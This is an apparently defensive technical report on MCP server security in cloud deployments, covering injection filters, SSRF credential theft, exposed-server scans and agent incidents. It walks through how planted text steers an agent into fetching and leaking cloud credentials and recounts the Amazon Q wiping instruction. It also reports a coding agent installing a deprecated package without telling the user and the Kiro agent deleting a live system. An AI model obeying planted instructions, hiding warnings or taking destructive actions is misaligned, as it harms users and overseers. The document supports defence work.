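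GuardionAI, which sells a competing filter, published a much less favourable result. Its *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* reports that Model Armor detected 10.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless prompts. The test isn't independent, and GuardionAI's own product came first. The AWS and Microsoft filters also did badly, detecting 5.7% and 27.9% of attacks. The test prompts may have been a kind that the cloud providers' filters handle poorly, and they may also have favoured GuardionAI's product.

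Suppose an agent reads 1,000 tool results, ten of which contain planted instructions. At GuardionAI's rates, Model Armor would stop about one of the ten and block about 47 harmless results. At Wavestone's 95%, it would stop nine or ten of the ten. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded.

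How well screening works may also depend on the language. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 safeguards, including Model Armor, on harmful content in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. On average, the safeguards scored five to six points lower in those languages than in English. The study didn't test prompt injection, but a company with data in those languages has reason to run its own tests.

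There appears to be no independent measurement yet of how well Model Armor screens MCP calls and results. Tool results differ from chat prompts because an attacker's sentence may be in one cell of a table with thousands of them. A company could plant harmless test instructions in its own data and count how many Model Armor catches, then run a normal day's queries and count the false alarms.

### Keeping data inside a perimeter

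If an injection gets past the filter, a company can still use Google's VPC Service Controls to limit where the agent sends data. The company sets a perimeter around its projects, and the controls block data from leaving it through Google's services, even when IAM allows the transfer.

*Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails* (Bhangale, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets an agent to copy a BigQuery dataset into an outside project. Neither IAM nor a firewall stops the copy, because the account is authorised and the traffic looks like ordinary BigQuery use. The perimeter blocks it because the destination is outside the company's projects.

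In June 2026, Google extended these rules to agents. An administrator can write a perimeter rule that names an agent's identity and checks the MCP tool's name or its read-only label. Bhangale describes an agent that can read data through the server for Google Workspace, the company's office software, but cannot send email.

Bhangale also writes that a perimeter stops a hijacked agent from sending data to an outside web address. This probably holds only when the transfer goes through a Google service that the perimeter protects. If an agent on a laptop has already received the customer list, it could send the list through another company's email tool, and Google would never see that request. Google Cloud therefore suggests running coding agents on a cloud workstation without internet access.

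Companies can also restrict which resources an agent may reach. A principal access boundary limits an identity to the company's own resources, whatever roles it holds elsewhere. An agent under such a boundary couldn't copy data into an attacker's storage bucket or read instructions left there. Alternatively, the company's network proxy can add a header to requests so that Google refuses access to other organisations' resources.

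The header affects everyone on the company's network, including staff who need to work with a partner's Google Cloud projects. A boundary on the analyst's own account would restrict the analyst in the same way. If the agent has its own identity, the company can apply the boundary to the agent alone.

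## How a forged request makes an MCP server give up cloud credentials

The access rules described so far work only if no one else can use the MCP server's credentials. Through server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker who gets the server to send one request to the wrong address may obtain a working cloud credential. They can then call the cloud's API directly, bypassing the MCP server, its tool restrictions and its logs.

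In the first seven months of 2026, researchers and vendors disclosed such flaws in Azure MCP Server, a Google server for databases, and a Microsoft server that people also run on AWS.

### From a web address to a credential

Many MCP tools take an address as an argument. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to turn a supplier's online price list into plain text, using an MCP server on a cloud machine. The model passes the page's address to a tool, the server downloads the page, and the text comes back in the tool result. An attack follows the same path with a different address:

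1. The attacker gets an address of their choice into a tool call. If the server requires no sign-in, they can call it directly. Otherwise, they can plant an instruction in something the model reads, such as the price list.
2. The server fetches the address without checking where it leads.
3. The address belongs to the metadata service, which returns temporary credentials for the machine's role.
4. The server puts the reply in the tool result, as it would with any other page.

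An attacker who called the server directly now has the credentials. If the attacker used prompt injection instead, the credentials are only in the model's context, so the attacker also has to make the model send them out. The same tool may be enough for that, since it can also contact outside addresses.

Some servers leak credentials without any request to the metadata service. A server that calls the cloud's API attaches its access token to each request. If an attacker can replace the API's address with that of their own machine, the server sends the token there. Checking the token's audience doesn't stop the attacker from using it, because they present it to the service it was issued for.

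The address can also point to an internal service, such as an administration page that has no password because only the company's own machines can reach it. The attacker then gets data from that service or control of it, not a cloud credential.

### MarkItDown on an AWS machine

Microsoft's MarkItDown server converts documents and web pages to Markdown, a simple text format. In January 2026, the security firm BlueRock reported that the server's conversion tool would fetch any address, including internal addresses and those of files on the machine. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways for Cloud* explains that an attacker could use the tool to extract AWS credentials if the server ran on an AWS virtual machine with the older version of the metadata service. Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, points out that the damage would depend on the permissions of the machine's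 role.

Microsoft replied that the scenario posed no significant risk to customers because a user would have to deliberately use the feature in an unintended way. The package's notes, which Socket reproduces, partly support this. According to them, the server has no authentication and runs with its user's privileges. The notes recommend accepting connections only from the same machine, which is the default and prevents someone else on the network from calling the server.

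But the model, rather than the user, may choose the address, and text planted in a document could change that choice while the user believes they are converting a price list. Microsoft's reply doesn't cover that case.

OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes a related flaw that could let a malicious program on a developer's machine use MarkItDown to read files it couldn't otherwise open, including stored AWS credentials. OX lists all versions as affected. Microsoft rejected the report because it considered the behaviour intended.

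### Azure MCP Server

The flaw in Azure MCP Server, CVE-2026-26118, let an attacker receive the server's token directly. According to Microsoft's advisory, available as GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26118* (2026), some tools that expected an Azure resource identifier also accepted a web address. The server then sent that address a request that could include its managed identity token.

The attacker needed some access to the agent but no administrator rights. Microsoft rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and notes that the attacker would gain only the managed identity's permissions, not control of the whole tenant. If the identity has the Contributor role, the attacker could still delete databases.

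Unlike the takeover through the command-line tool, this attack needed only one outgoing request. A Microsoft employee found the flaw, and the company published the fix on 10 March 2026. Ten days later, it expanded the advisory to list the packages in which it distributes the server. A team that checked only the original advisory may therefore have overlooked the package it uses.

### Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases

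MCP Toolbox for Databases is an open-source server that customers run themselves, unlike Google's managed servers. Besides database tools, it has a general component for calling web services. The operator sets the service's address, and the caller can supply part of the path.

The Toolbox ran some checks on the caller's input, but according to MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), it followed redirects without checking where they led. Some websites have a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains. If the operator's web service had such a page, a crafted path could send the Toolbox through it to an internal address, even if the operator had chosen a service they trusted.

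The attacker might not have to contact the Toolbox directly. IONIX's *CVE-2026-14540* points out that an agent could read a malicious value from a database and pass it to the web tool as a path. A company that uses only the database tools is probably not exposed to this flaw, and that may matter more to its priorities than the severity rating. Google scores the flaw at 8.0 (high), while sec-certs' *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) lists it as medium.

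IONIX lists the metadata service as a possible target. That is plausible for a Toolbox on an AWS machine with the older metadata service. On Google Cloud machines, the metadata server rejects requests without a particular header, so a simple redirect would probably fail.

A second Toolbox flaw could leak Google credentials. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) describes a tool for reading health records that accepted the address of the next page of results as input. The tool attached an access token to every request, whatever the destination, so an attacker who supplied the address could collect the token, much as in the Azure flaw. The token belonged to the user or to the server's service account, depending on the configuration. The flaw affected Toolbox versions 0.19.1 to 1.4.0 and has a score of 8.4.

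| | MarkItDown on AWS | Azure MCP Server | MCP Toolbox, redirect flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Petri gives no range | 1.0.0 and 1.0.1; 2.0.0-beta.1 to beta.16 | 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 |
| What an attacker could reach | Any web address or local file, including the role's credentials | The managed identity's token and whatever it permits | Internal services and outside addresses |
| Response | Microsoft saw no significant risk | Fixed in 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17 | Fixed in 1.5.0 |
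| Reported attacks | Petri mentions none | None known to Microsoft in March 2026 | None in Google's July 2026 record; IONIX refers to attempts |

According to a later record from GCVE (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using the Azure flaw either. The record also includes an automated forecast from late October that put the probability of exploitation at about 1%. IONIX writes that it is tracking "ongoing exploitation attempts" against the Toolbox, but it gives no dates, targets or other evidence. Companies should still update to version 1.5.0, which has been available since 18 June 2026. The CVE record for the redirect flaw appeared only on 31 July, so for six weeks nobody could have found the update by searching for the CVE number.

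### What BlueRock counted

BlueRock also examined more than 7,000 MCP servers and found an SSRF exposure similar to MarkItDown's in 36.7% of them. CloudTweaks (2026) cautions that this figure reflects the pattern BlueRock scanned for and the servers it chose, not the rate across the industry. CloudSEK, a security firm, more bluntly describes the same share of servers as "vulnerable to SSRF".

The figure is best read as a count of possible flaws, not of servers from which BlueRock obtained credentials. A server that fetches any address it is given exposes cloud credentials only if it runs on a cloud machine with a role attached, the metadata service accepts its request, and an attacker can influence the address. A server on a laptop may match the same pattern but have no metadata service to query.

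Oliveira and Fiser's *Hunt Them All*, a separate study of more than 19,000 MCP server repositories, found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities identified by AI were exploitable. That percentage can't be applied directly to BlueRock's count, because the two studies looked for different flaws with different methods. But it suggests that a company should test its own servers before concluding that a third of them are open to attack.

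### Is the protocol to blame?

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argues that SSRF in MCP servers has a structural cause. In May 2026, he predicted that, if he was right, teams with no shared code or owner would keep making the same mistake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations have since fixed such flaws after he contacted them:

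- **Google** fixed the redirect flaw in the Toolbox and credited him.
- **JPMorgan Chase** had a documentation server with two tools for fetching content. One checked addresses against a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address.
- **Weaviate**, which makes a database for AI applications, restricted the addresses in its Google module to Google's own API hosts.
- **DINUM**, the French government's digital directorate, had the flaw in its server for the national open-data platform.
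- **Tangerang**, a city in Indonesia, fixed a flaw of the same type.

Mohiuddin also says that five US federal servers still have open findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims. Most of these details come from him, although Google's record confirms the Toolbox flaw. He rates JPMorgan's flaw as medium severity, and a flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7 scored only 2.7 out of 10, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026).

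Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* independently supports part of his argument. It explains that MCP deliberately lets developers decide how a server communicates with the systems behind it, including which privileges it has there. Akamai examined about 300 official MCP servers and found serious flaws in three widely used projects. These were flaws such as missing authentication and unsafe database queries rather than SSRF, but each was in the part of the server that the protocol leaves to developers.

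Cloud providers' own MCP servers have had this flaw too. In 2025, Tenable reported that someone without an account could make the MCP server for Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation site, send arbitrary web requests.

Still, the five fixes don't prove that MCP causes the flaw. SSRF was common in web applications long before MCP, and Mohiuddin was looking for it. To show that MCP makes it more likely, he would need to compare MCP servers with similar programs that don't use the protocol. Developers can avoid the mistake. One of JPMorgan's two tools checked addresses, and the AWS project from which JPMorgan had copied the component never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

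MCP changes who can supply the address. In an ordinary application, an attacker usually has to reach the web form or API that accepts it, but with an MCP server, writing text that a model will read may be enough. Developers who assume that a tool's arguments come from a trusted colleague are therefore more likely to be wrong, even if the coding mistake is an old one.

Mohiuddin makes this point in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, under the name Syed (2026). The draft goes too far in saying that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements, since the sign-in rules alone contain many. It had no official standing and was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

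The draft also describes "protocol pivoting", in which a planted instruction passes from one agent to another. Because the second agent trusts the first, it may carry out a request that it would have refused from an unknown source. Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers this a form of prompt injection, not a new class of attack. Either way, to guard against SSRF, the server that sends the request has to check the address, whichever agent supplied it.

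### Which defences would have worked

Each defence blocks a different part of the attack, so its value depends on how the credentials leave:

| Defence | MarkItDown on AWS | Azure MCP Server | MCP Toolbox, redirect flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer metadata service, or required headers | Stops a simple fetch of the credentials | No effect, because the server sends its token itself | Protects the metadata service but not other internal services |
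| Blocking internal addresses | Stops the theft | No effect if the attacker's address is public | Stops requests to internal services |
| Allowing only named hosts | Stops the theft, but limits what users can convert | Stops the theft | Stops it if the check also covers redirects |
| Outbound network rules | Stop the theft if they cover the metadata service | Stop it if they permit only the company's own resources | Stop requests to destinations outside the rules |
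| Narrow role | Limits what the thief can do | Limits what the thief can do | Limits the use of any stolen credentials |

#### The metadata service

AWS's older metadata service, IMDSv1, answers a plain web request, so any tool that can download a page can read credentials from it. A tool that only downloads pages can't read credentials from IMDSv2, because it can't send the HTTP PUT request needed to get a session token or include that token in a header when requesting the credentials.

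The customer also has to turn off IMDSv1, because an attacker can still use it on a machine that accepts both versions. BlueRock recommends IMDSv2, but Petri reports, without giving a figure, that most AWS machines still rely on IMDSv1.

Azure and Google Cloud use a simpler check, which requires each request to include a fixed header (`Metadata: true` on Azure and `Metadata-Flavor: Google` on Google Cloud). An ordinary page download doesn't include this header, but a tool that lets its caller set headers can pass the check. To get past IMDSv2, the caller must also be able to choose the HTTP method and use the first reply in a second request.

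None of the three services can keep out an attacker who runs code on the machine, because that code can make the same requests as any legitimate program there.

#### Checks on the address

A server can refuse internal addresses, but it has to check the IP address a name resolves to, not just the text the caller supplied. With DNS rebinding, an attacker can make the name resolve to a harmless address during the check and to the metadata service a moment later. Mohiuddin's draft therefore requires the server to check the address when it connects, and again for every redirect.

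Lists of forbidden addresses can have gaps. The MCP Registry, a public directory of MCP servers, downloads a file from each publisher's domain and used a filter to block requests to internal addresses. According to GCVE (2026), the filter missed several kinds of IPv6 address, including some that translate to IPv4 addresses. Version 1.7.7 fixed this.

Blocking internal addresses also doesn't stop a server from sending its token to the attacker's own machine, which has a normal public address. It would not have prevented the token theft in the Azure flaw or the Toolbox's health-records flaw. Servers that attach credentials need a list of permitted hosts instead, like the one Weaviate adopted. The list should be specific, because an attacker can also rent a machine or create a storage account in the same cloud.

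A converter such as MarkItDown can't be limited to a short list of hosts if people use it for pages from anywhere on the web. It also doesn't need to attach cloud credentials to its requests, so blocking internal addresses is the more useful check for this kind of server.

Version 1.5.0 of the Toolbox checks resolved addresses and lets operators permit or block particular ranges. It also has an `allowPrivateNetworks` setting, which opens every private network and would restore much of the original risk. An operator whose tools call one internal service should try permitting only that service's range first.

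#### Outbound network rules

Rules enforced outside the MCP server still work when the server's own check has a mistake. IONIX recommends that companies that can't update the Toolbox block the IP address range containing the metadata service as a stopgap, either on a firewall or in the cloud network's settings. The network settings don't work for this on AWS and Google Cloud, because the network's ordinary firewall rules don't apply to traffic between a machine and its own metadata service. There, the operator has to set the block on the machine or the container.

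Blocking the metadata service can also break an MCP server that gets its own credentials there. A document converter can run without the service, so its operator can block it completely. Azure MCP Server needs the service when it uses a managed identity, so its operator has to rely on rules that restrict which other destinations the server can reach. Allowing all of Azure's addresses would not be enough, because the attacker can rent one.

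#### The role behind the credentials

A narrow role is the only defence in the table that still helps after every check on the request has failed, though it doesn't prevent theft. For a converter, it is best if the customer attaches no role to the machine, because the metadata service then has no role credentials to return.

On-behalf-of access, in which a tool uses each person's own token, can also reduce the damage. If the Toolbox's health-records tool worked this way, the flaw exposed one user's permissions at a time rather than those of a shared service account.

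#### Testing a server

Mohiuddin's scanner, mcp-safeguard, tests a running server with three requests: one to a harmless outside host, one that redirects to a forbidden address, and one directly to the metadata service. A server that blocks the direct request may still follow the redirect, as the Toolbox flaw shows. So far, he has reported results only from test servers built to contain such flaws.

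These tests might miss the Azure type of flaw, in which the destination is public and the danger is the token attached to the request. A company can check for this flaw by pointing the tool at a web server it controls, using a test identity with no useful permissions, and seeing whether a token arrives with the request.

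## What scans of self-run MCP servers found

Several groups have tried to measure how common insecure MCP servers are. Some searched the internet for servers that responded, and others examined source code or documentation. Their headline figures range from 4% to 92%, mainly because they counted different things, such as missing login methods or attacks that would work.

### Servers that answer strangers

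In July 2025, the security company Trend Micro found 492 MCP servers on the internet that neither required clients to sign in nor encrypted their traffic. A few months later it found 1,467, according to *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*, which it published under its AI brand, TrendAI. Seventy of these servers offered a tool called `execute_sql`, which runs database queries, and at least three had a tool for reading patients' medical notes.

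TrendAI reports which tools the servers listed, not what data they returned, so some of the 70 may connect only to a test database. The number of MCP servers was also growing, so the rise doesn't show that operators became more careless. One public directory, mcp.so, grew from 714 servers to 16,098 between January and July 2025, according to Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*.

In a May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems and sent each an MCP handshake. Of the 7,973 live servers that replied, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. The researchers did not call tools on all these servers, so the 40.55% may include some that, like Google's, show their tools to anyone but check permissions on each call.

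Most of the open servers the researchers examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one exposed a company's internal customer database, where anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one sign-in flaw in every one. They selected these from 2,428, keeping only servers that let any client register itself and that an outsider could test from start to finish. They excluded 316 because of strict company access controls, so the result probably doesn't describe well-guarded internal servers.

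In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, called tools on the servers. He confirmed 640 live servers in July 2026, tested 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, but some of these may have required another credential, such as an API key. Only one scan counted servers whose tools anyone could call without a credential, and it found 106 out of 464, or about 23%.

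Some of the 68 findings rest on indirect evidence. In one SSRF case, a server took 11.9 seconds to respond when Padilla gave it the address of AWS's metadata service, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. The delay suggests that the server tried to reach the address, but the attempt may have timed out, so the delay doesn't show that the server could obtain credentials.

Of the 464 servers that answered on 21 July, 193 did not answer three days later. A company that scans its network once a quarter could miss many such short-lived servers.

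### From a flagged line of code to a working attack

Code reviews can also cover servers that never appear on the internet. For their study of 19,000 repositories, Oliveira and Fiser, who work for Trend Micro, had an AI agent look for vulnerabilities, then narrowed down the results:

1. The agent flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities.
2. A second pass with the same model left just over 15,000.
3. The researchers drew 2,287 of these at random, and an agent based on a different model kept 438.
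4. They checked the 438 by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable, which is 4.1% of the random sample.

More than half of the 438 failed the manual check because the agent had ignored the context. For example, it reported that an attacker could use SQL injection to change a database that the server already let its users change.

The 4.1% also depends on what counted as a vulnerability. The researchers told the agent to ignore missing authentication because most MCP servers have no authentication. Trend Micro's internet scans counted that fault, so a server could be among the 1,467 exposed ones and have no vulnerability under the code review's definition.

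Oliveira and Fiser estimate that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories contain an exploitable flaw, most likely about 770. They got 770 by multiplying the number of repositories by 4.1%, but 4.1% is a share of flagged findings. Taking 4.1% of the 15,000 findings gives about 610 flaws, and one repository can have several. The estimate of 770 therefore looks too high, unless the second model discarded many real flaws.

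In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026), a researcher at Texas Tech University, scanned the code of 14,353 servers in the official MCP registry for suspicious patterns and measured how often the automated scanner was wrong. The scanner reported high-severity findings in 11.1% of the servers. A manual check of 294 findings of all severities showed that only 56% were real, and correcting for the errors reduced the high-severity share to about 7.6%. For command injection, where an attacker gets a server to run operating-system commands, the share fell from 1.06% to 0.18%. The corrected figures still count servers with risky code, not actual attacks.

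At the other extreme, *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) reports at least one "weakness" in 86% of 222 Python servers. Three analysis programs produced 15,962 findings, about 72 per server, and the study matched them to a general catalogue of software weaknesses. These findings are possible flaws, as are those counted in BlueRock's SSRF figure.

Akamai used an AI-supported tool to examine how about 300 official servers communicate with the systems behind them. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study for the security company Astrix, used a language model to read the README files, or introductory instructions, of 5,205 projects. Its results describe what developers tell users to do, which may differ from what the code allows.

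| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI | Servers found on the internet | Servers without sign-in or encryption | 492, later 1,467 | Security vendor |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | Servers without authentication | 40.55% | University researchers |
| Padilla | 414 live remote servers | Vulnerabilities worth reporting | 68 | Independent researcher |
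| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 AI-flagged findings | Findings confirmed as exploitable | 4.1% | Security vendor |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers | Servers with high-severity patterns | 11.1%, or 7.6% corrected | University researcher |
| Akamai | About 300 official servers | Projects with confirmed vulnerabilities | 3 | Security vendor |
| Skverer | README files of 5,205 projects | Servers that use static keys or tokens | 53% | Security vendor |

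These percentages can't be added together, because the same project may appear in several samples and some studies count findings rather than servers. They also don't show a trend. The share using OAuth is 8.5% in Skverer's study and 30.45% in the later one by Zhou and colleagues, but the first looked mainly at how servers sign in to the services behind them, while the second looked at how clients sign in to servers.

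Trend Micro, Akamai and Astrix all sell security products, so they have a reason to emphasise danger. But the lowest percentage in the table comes from a vendor that checked its findings by hand, so a study's definition explains its figures better than what its author sells.

### Three database servers

In Akamai's three cases, existing checks missed the dangerous input. The server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, verified each user and inspected each query. But it placed an unchecked database name in front of the query and inspected only the first part of the combined text. Anyone with access to a connected client could therefore run their own database commands. Apache released a fix on 30 December 2025.

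The server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, required no sign-in when it ran over HTTP, and it accepted connections from any network that could reach the machine. It checked only that a query began with SELECT. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. StarTree, the company that develops the server, added OAuth in October 2025, but operators have to turn it on. Akamai says the weak query check is still in the code.

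One tool in Alibaba's server for its RDS database service let callers search descriptions of database tables without signing in. This could reveal how a company organises its data, though not the records themselves. Alibaba decided not to fix the flaw, and all versions are affected. An operator can block outside connections to the server. For Doris and Pinot, using a database account that can read only the necessary tables would also limit the damage from an attack.

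### Two unofficial cloud servers without a fix

Trend Micro also found critical flaws in two open-source servers that let a model run AWS or Azure commands. Neither is a provider's official server, although their names are easy to confuse with official ones. The unofficial AWS server, listed on PyPI as *AWS MCP Server*, has the same name as AWS's managed server.

A developer known as alexei-led maintains that server, `aws-mcp-server`. Its two flaws, CVE-2026-5058 and CVE-2026-5059, each score 9.8 out of 10. The server doesn't properly validate a caller's text before using it in an operating-system command, so an attacker can run code on the machine without signing in.

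Trend Micro's vulnerability disclosure programme, the Zero Day Initiative, reported the first flaw in September 2025. The maintainer rejected the report in December, and the initiative published it without a fix on 30 March 2026 as *(0Day) aws-mcp-server Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. The only advice in the advisory is to restrict access to the server.

The second flaw also appears to be unfixed. In May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-5059* (2026) listed all versions up to 1.7.0 as affected and gave no solution. In July, OSV's *aws-mcp has a Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) still listed no fixed version, and 1.7.0 is the version PyPI offers. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, shows that the developer renamed the project `cloud-mcp-server`. Its June 2026 record dates the last code change to February, before the advisories came out.

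In *AWS Model Context Protocol Server*, the maintainer, alexei-led, treats IAM as the primary protection and says the server doesn't filter AWS commands. IAM limits what an intruder can do in AWS, but not on the machine itself, where they may find other credentials. The project recommends Docker, which runs the server in an isolated container, as a safer option. But its example gives the container read-only access to the user's whole folder of AWS credentials, so an intruder inside the container could read every key there.

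By default the server runs locally, so strangers can't connect to it. An attacker might still reach it through a prompt injection. GCVE's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025) describes an earlier flaw of this kind, which version 1.3.0 fixed. The project's Docker command for HTTP is riskier because Docker normally opens the port on all the machine's network interfaces. Changing `-p 8000:8000` to `-p 127.0.0.1:8000:8000` limits the server to connections from the same machine.

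The Azure flaw is in `azure-cli-mcp`, whose build file names Julien Dubois as the developer. It is separate from the flaw in Microsoft's main server. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Azure MCP AzureCliService Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes the same kind of flaw, also scored 9.8. The initiative lists Microsoft as the vendor and says the company rated the flaw only "Moderate". The initiative published the advisory, ZDI-26-226, on 24 March 2026 without a fix or a CVE number.

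TrendAI writes that attackers are now targeting cloud MCP servers, but it describes no attack on either project. Even so, companies have little reason to keep using either one, since AWS and Microsoft maintain servers that do the same work.

Coding agents can also install abandoned MCP servers, which nobody will patch. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that the security company Glow examined sessions in which an agent installed or suggested such a server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from its training data. Because Glow looked only at these sessions, the figure doesn't show how often agents choose abandoned packages.

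In one session, the agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. The abandoned packages that Glow counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. Ordinary inventories can miss these servers because the agent starts them with a single command and never adds them to a project's list of dependencies, so a company has to check the settings of AI applications on laptops as well as its own code.

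### How stored keys leak

Many self-run servers need a credential for the service behind them. If that service doesn't support OAuth, the user often has to supply a long-lived API key. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) identifies configuration files as one common place to store such keys. TrendAI found that 48% of the 19,000 projects recommend storing secrets in plain-text settings files. Skverer reports that 79% of servers with API keys read them from environment variables.

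Environment variables can be safe if a secure program sets them when it starts the server. They are dangerous when their values come from a file, because any program running under the engineer's account can usually read it. The file may also end up in a backup or a shared code repository. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes servers in a public directory with leaked credentials. The researchers sent the directory a list and received no reply.

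The agent can also read the file. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test by OX Security with the coding agent Claude Code. A malicious server requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a file of secrets and received it without another prompt to the user. Anthropic replied that the permission works as documented.

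Some setups send credentials to another company. A copy of the `azure-cli-mcp` instructions on LangDB shows an Azure client secret in the settings and warns that one installation method sends the secret to the hosting service Smithery.

Keys can also leak through logs. OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, puts token mismanagement and secret exposure first in its draft top ten for MCP, according to *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities* (Doerrfeld, 2026). The ranking fits how widespread stored keys are, but it doesn't measure how often attackers use them.

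### Replacing a stored key

For access to the cloud itself, it is usually best to replace a stored key with a method that doesn't need one. A server on a cloud machine can use the role or managed identity attached to that machine, and one that runs elsewhere can use workload identity federation. For example, pkg.go.dev's *Azure API MCP* (2026) lists support for both managed and workload identity in a server that runs Azure commands.

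On a laptop, the engineer can sign in through the company's login service and give the MCP server only the name of an AWS profile. This invented server reads information about backups. Its old settings contain a permanent key:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "backup-reader": {
      "command": "backup-reader-mcp",
      "env": {
        "AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID": "EXAMPLE-KEY-ID",
        "AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY": "example-secret-not-real"
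      }
    }
  }
}
```

The new settings contain no secret:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "backup-reader": {
      "command": "backup-reader-mcp",
      "env": {
        "AWS_PROFILE": "backup-readonly"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The profile has to use the company login and a role that can only read backups. A profile that points to a permanent key in AWS's credentials file only moves the key to another file. The engineer must also remove old keys from the environment, because AWS tools normally look there first and would keep using them. An administrator should also disable the old key, since copies in backups or code history will otherwise still work. The server needs neither the key nor the profile if it runs on an AWS machine with a suitable role attached.

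Some services accept only a permanent key or password. The company can keep it in AWS Secrets Manager, Azure Key Vault or Google Cloud Secret Manager and let the MCP server's cloud identity retrieve it. The server can still have direct access to the plain-text credential, although TrendAI says it never does. Astrix's free tool, for instance, fetches the secret from AWS Secrets Manager and puts it in the server's environment variables. This keeps the secret out of a settings file, but an intruder who takes over the server can still read it. Skverer acknowledges that the tool doesn't narrow a key's permissions or shorten its life. Replacing the key regularly helps limit its life, but a server that reads the key only at startup must be restarted each time.

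### What a managed server takes over

| Fault | What the provider handles | What stays with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched server code | Fixes the managed server | Updating local proxies and removing old self-run servers |
| Tool calls without sign-in | Checks the caller's identity | Deciding who may connect an agent |
| Command injection on the server | Protects the machine it runs on | Limiting what the agent's role can do |
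| Keys in the server's settings | Runs the server, so the customer has no such file | Replacing permanent keys that the client or proxy uses |
| Instructions planted in data | May offer a filter, as Google does | Turning the filter on and limiting the agent's access |

Users run Azure MCP Server themselves, so they are still responsible for all these tasks. Managed servers cover only the provider's own services, so a company that connects an agent to its Doris database still has to secure the MCP server it uses for that connection.

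Customers don't have to patch remote servers run by other companies, but those servers can change after approval. Kraishan found that 370 of 8,900 servers with several published versions had moved to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the protocol doesn't notify clients that already use the server. Kraishan recommends that clients store the original host and warn the user if it changes. This warning wouldn't appear if a stranger bought the host's expired domain, because the host name would stay the same. OX Security found that more than 2% of the 5,095 host names it checked no longer worked, and some were available to buy.

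## Agents that do damage with valid permissions

An agent can delete a database using a valid token, a well-maintained MCP server and a role that permits the deletion. IAM would accept the request because it has no information about why the agent made it. An attacker may have steered the model with planted text, or the model may have made a mistake by itself. Gaire and colleagues argue that MCP blurs the distinction between attacks and mistakes, because a planted document can lead a model to treat an unauthorised deletion as authorised.

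### The instruction inside Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from AWS, available as an extension for Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, an attacker added instructions to the extension's code for the assistant to destroy users' data. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the instructions targeted local files, S3 buckets, virtual machines and IAM users, and described the deletions as system cleanup.

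AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the instruction to a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions in the extension's build configuration. The attacker used the token to commit code to the public repository, and the next release automatically included that code. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the release, version 1.84.0, to 17 July and its discovery to 23 July.

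AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing in any customer's account. Without that error, the assistant would probably have used whatever AWS credentials it found on each developer's laptop. AWS withdrew the version and told customers to upgrade to 1.85.0.

The attack targeted commands run by Amazon Q's command-line tool and didn't use MCP, so a rule that denies deletions through AWS's MCP servers would not have applied. A developer role without permission to delete buckets would have protected them, and a confirmation prompt might also have done so.

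### The Kiro interruption

In December 2025, an interruption in one Region affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. The Financial Times later linked it to Kiro, a newer AWS coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report, which describes a 13-hour outage after engineers let the agent make changes without oversight. The tools reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to review the changes.

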